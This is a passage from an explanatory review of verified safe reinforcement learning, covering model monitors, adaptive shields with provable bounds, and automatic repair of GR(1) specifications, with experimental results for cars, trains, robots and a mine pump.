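The experiments simulated a car with adaptive cruise control, which should follow another car without hitting it or losing it. Fulton and Platzer excluded starting states from which even full braking would end in a crash. In some runs they added a disturbance that the model did not include, a 5 per cent chance of moving the cars two units closer together. The table shows how many starting states led to each result after 100,000 training steps.

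| Learner and world | Crash | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, accurate model | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Without monitors, same world | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With monitors, unmodelled disturbance | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Without monitors, same disturbance | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors prevented almost all crashes even when the model was wrong, but the ordinary learner was a weak baseline, since it crashed from four in five starting states. The monitored car mostly stayed safe by braking too much, and it lost the other car from 96 per cent of starting states. With larger disturbances, the variant that rewards returning to the model did somewhat better. At the highest level tested, it crashed from 34 starting states, compared with 41 for the basic method. The difference is small, and Fulton and Platzer report no measure of variation.

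People can also use a verified model to look for mismatches before deployment. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, proved that a car in a single lane avoids collisions on trips of any length. When they applied the model to the simulator that came with their case study, they found that the simulator didn't match its written specification.

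### Acting safely under several models

A year later, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) replaced the single model with a set of candidates, each with its own proof. An engineer produces the candidates from an initial model through "verification-preserving model updates", which change the equations, the controller and the proof together so that each new model is also verified. One update, "Add Disturbance Term", inserts a noise term into the equations of motion, tightens the conditions under which the controller may act, and adjusts the proof to match. Another turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle. The computations are heavy, so they are easiest to do before the agent starts work.

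During operation, the agent removes every candidate whose model monitor rejects the last transition. It then chooses among the actions that are safe under all the remaining candidates. If the original set contains the true model, the agent never removes it, because its monitor accepts every transition that occurs. Every action the agent takes is therefore safe under the true model, so the agent never reaches an unsafe state.

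An active version of the algorithm also prefers actions that help tell the candidates apart. If every state has a safe action that distinguishes a false candidate from the true one, the probability of eliminating the false one tends to 1.

This method helps less in the corridor. Suppose one candidate allows gusts of up to one cell and another allows gusts of up to two. While both remain, the robot takes only actions that are safe with two-cell gusts. If a two-cell gust comes, it rules out the first candidate and does no harm, because the robot was already prepared for it. If none ever comes, the second candidate remains, because it also allows calm weather. So the robot has to be careful forever, as if the engineer had verified it for two-cell gusts from the beginning.

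The method helps more when the candidate models make conflicting predictions. In the main experiment, the car's acceleration was its command multiplied by an unknown random factor that stayed the same throughout each episode, so observations could quickly rule out wrong values. Over 1,000 training episodes, the method had no crashes, while justified speculative control had 204 and earned less reward. In a second experiment, a car had to cross an intersection and then avoid a pedestrian. The method restored the full set of candidates at the start of the second task, since models refuted at the intersection might be right for the pedestrian.

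These results don't show how the agent would cope with an unforeseen disturbance, because the engineers had supplied the right kind of model. If the true model is missing, every candidate may be wrong in the same way, and an action that is safe under all of them can still cause harm. Observations may eventually refute every candidate, and the proof then gives no guidance about what to do.

Adding candidates reduces this risk but may leave the agent with nothing it can safely do. For example, a boat might have a normal rudder under one candidate and a reversed one under another. If a rock is straight ahead and there is no time to stop, no rudder setting is safe under both. The safety theorem assumes such cases don't arise.

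### Proofs with adjustable bounds

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extended this work from a finite list of models to unknown quantities with adjustable bounds. The method produces a shield, a program that checks each action an agent proposes and replaces any it can't show to be safe. An expert proves the shield correct once for all permitted values of the bounds. The agent then tightens the bounds as it learns, with no further proof.

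In one example, a train at position x with speed v must stop before position e. If the controller commands an acceleration u, the train's real acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The shield knows only that θ is at least θ_low and φ is at most φ_high. When the driver brakes at the maximum rate B, the train must therefore slow down at a rate of at least θ_low × B − φ_high. The invariant requires this rate to be positive and the stopping distance to fit into the remaining track:

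x + v² / (2(θ_low × B − φ_high)) ≤ e

Suppose v is 20 metres per second and B is 1 metre per second squared. If θ_low is 0.8 and φ_high is 0.3, the guaranteed braking rate is 0.5 metres per second squared and the shield must allow 400 metres for stopping. If measurements raise θ_low to 0.9 and lower φ_high to 0.1, the stopping distance falls to 250 metres, so the train can go fast for longer.

The measurements contain random errors, so each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. In another example, the track's slope adds an unknown amount f(x) to the train's motion at position x, and f changes by at most k per metre. Suppose the train has n measurements ω₁ to ωₙ, taken at positions x₁ to xₙ, with independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation σ. With probability at least 1 − ε,

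f(x) ≤ the average of (ωᵢ + k × |x − xᵢ|) + σ × z / √n,

where z is the value that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability ε. The term k × |x − xᵢ| allows for the change in slope between the place of the measurement and the train's current position. Averaging more measurements reduces the last term, but it brings in measurements from further away.

Each such bound uses up ε from a "safety budget", the total probability of failure that people are willing to accept. When the budget runs out, the agent keeps using its current bounds. It must choose which measurements to average without looking at their values, because otherwise it could pick the ones that make the track seem safest. It also can't reuse a measurement in a later control cycle.

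Feng and colleagues tested the shield in simulations of a train on a hill, a train on varied tracks, a robot looking for a bridge at night, and an aircraft avoiding another aircraft. They ran each setting three times. In the table, a "fixed shield" never updates its bounds.

| Task | Average crashes in training without a shield | Score without a shield | Score with a fixed shield | Score with the adaptive shield |
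|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a hill | 111 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train, irregular tracks and accurate sensors | 103 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train, smoother tracks and noisier sensors | 94 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot at the river | 326 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft | 987 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

Neither shield allowed a crash, but the adaptive shield let the agent do its job much better than the fixed one did. The robot with the fixed shield never learned to cross the river. Shielding added at most 15 per cent to the training time. Of the 32 statements that the experts had to prove, 27 could be proved automatically or nearly so, and an experienced user could prove each of the others in under an hour.

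With this method, the agent starts with a wide range of possibilities and only narrows it, so the proof for the initial range covers every later one. An unmodelled disturbance requires widening the range. If ice makes the brakes weaker than θ_low allows, the shield can't lower the bound again, and the actions it permits may be unsafe.

Other recent methods also learn within limits that people set in advance. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a set of probabilistic models that contains the true one with a chosen level of confidence. Its shield permits exactly the policies that are safe under every model in the set. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its shield while the agent is learning, but it assumes that the world doesn't change and that the possible transitions are known, so it learns only their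 probabilities. If the list of transitions omitted a two-cell gust, the method couldn't learn the gust's probability. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) adapts to changes in how the world behaves, but it bounds the average rate of harm instead of proving that each run is safe.

### Rewriting a broken assumption

Many controllers are built from a specification of the form "assumptions → guarantees", which counts as true whenever the assumptions are false. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) points out that the specification therefore allows the controller to do anything once an assumption fails.

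In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) rewrite the specification when an unmodelled disturbance appears. GR(1) is a restricted form of temporal logic for which a program can construct a controller in polynomial time. In one of their examples, a mine pump must run after the water gets high but must be off after methane appears, because running it then could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together.

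If high water and methane occur together in the mine, a monitor detects the broken assumption and the agent pauses. A learning program weakens the assumptions just enough to permit what has happened, and a second program tests whether any controller can still meet all the guarantees. None can, because high water requires the pump to be on and methane requires it to be off. The learning program therefore also weakens a guarantee, so that high water requires pumping only when there is no methane. The second program then builds a new shield.

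In tests with methane and high water together, the agent with the adaptive shield met the repaired specification every time. An agent whose shield enforced both original guarantees succeeded in training but failed every test, because the shield sometimes permitted no action. The method also worked in the video game Seaquest, where a submarine's oxygen began to run out twice as fast as the specification assumed. The repair kept the requirement that the submarine never run out of oxygen and dropped some of the requirements that it reach divers.

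Success in these tests meant meeting the weakened guarantees. The mine can still flood if the methane stays. Georgescu and colleagues could prove that the water will eventually go down only by assuming that the methane sometimes clears for two steps. A person can read the program's output to see which guarantee it has weakened. For a serious hazard, a person should probably approve the change, though there may be no time for that.

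There are usually several possible repairs, and *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* explores a range of them. In its case studies, this worked better than dropping the broken assumptions and the guarantees that no controller could meet. The paper also warns that people may choose assumptions because they make a controller possible rather than because they describe the world.

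### Detecting a disturbance in time

A monitor detects a disturbance only after it has happened. If the first two-cell gust comes when the corridor robot is on cell 2, the robot advances to 3, lands on 5 and can repair its policy. If the gust comes when the robot is on cell 6 or 8, the robot falls. Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees may not hold at the moment their monitor detects a violation. The environment can also keep changing while the agent is paused and a program searches for a repair, and that search can be slow for large specifications.

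A safety margin can give the agent time to react. Suppose the robot starts somewhere in cells 0 to 5, advances only from cells 0 to 3, and otherwise retreats one cell. With the modelled gusts, it never goes beyond cell 5. A single unexpected gust of up to four cells can then push it no farther than cell 8, so it survives to detect the mismatch. The drawback is that the robot can't work at the far end of the corridor.

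A monitor also compares the model only with what the agent measures. If every measured transition fits the model, the safety condition has held so far for the measured variables, whatever caused the transitions. But the corridor robot measures only its cell, so it would not detect a crack spreading through the floor. A vehicle that doesn't measure whether its pump works detects a pump failure only when it tries to dive and stays on the surface.

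*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) recommends monitoring physical assumptions as well as task failures, and restricting the robot before recovery becomes impossible. For example, a wind gauge could warn the corridor robot to stay away from the drop before a strong gust arrives. The paper also advises against making alarms less sensitive just to reduce interruptions, because this can hide a decline in safety. Some statistical monitors limit the rate of false alarms on successful runs, but this doesn't ensure that they detect failures or that the robot responds safely to an alarm.
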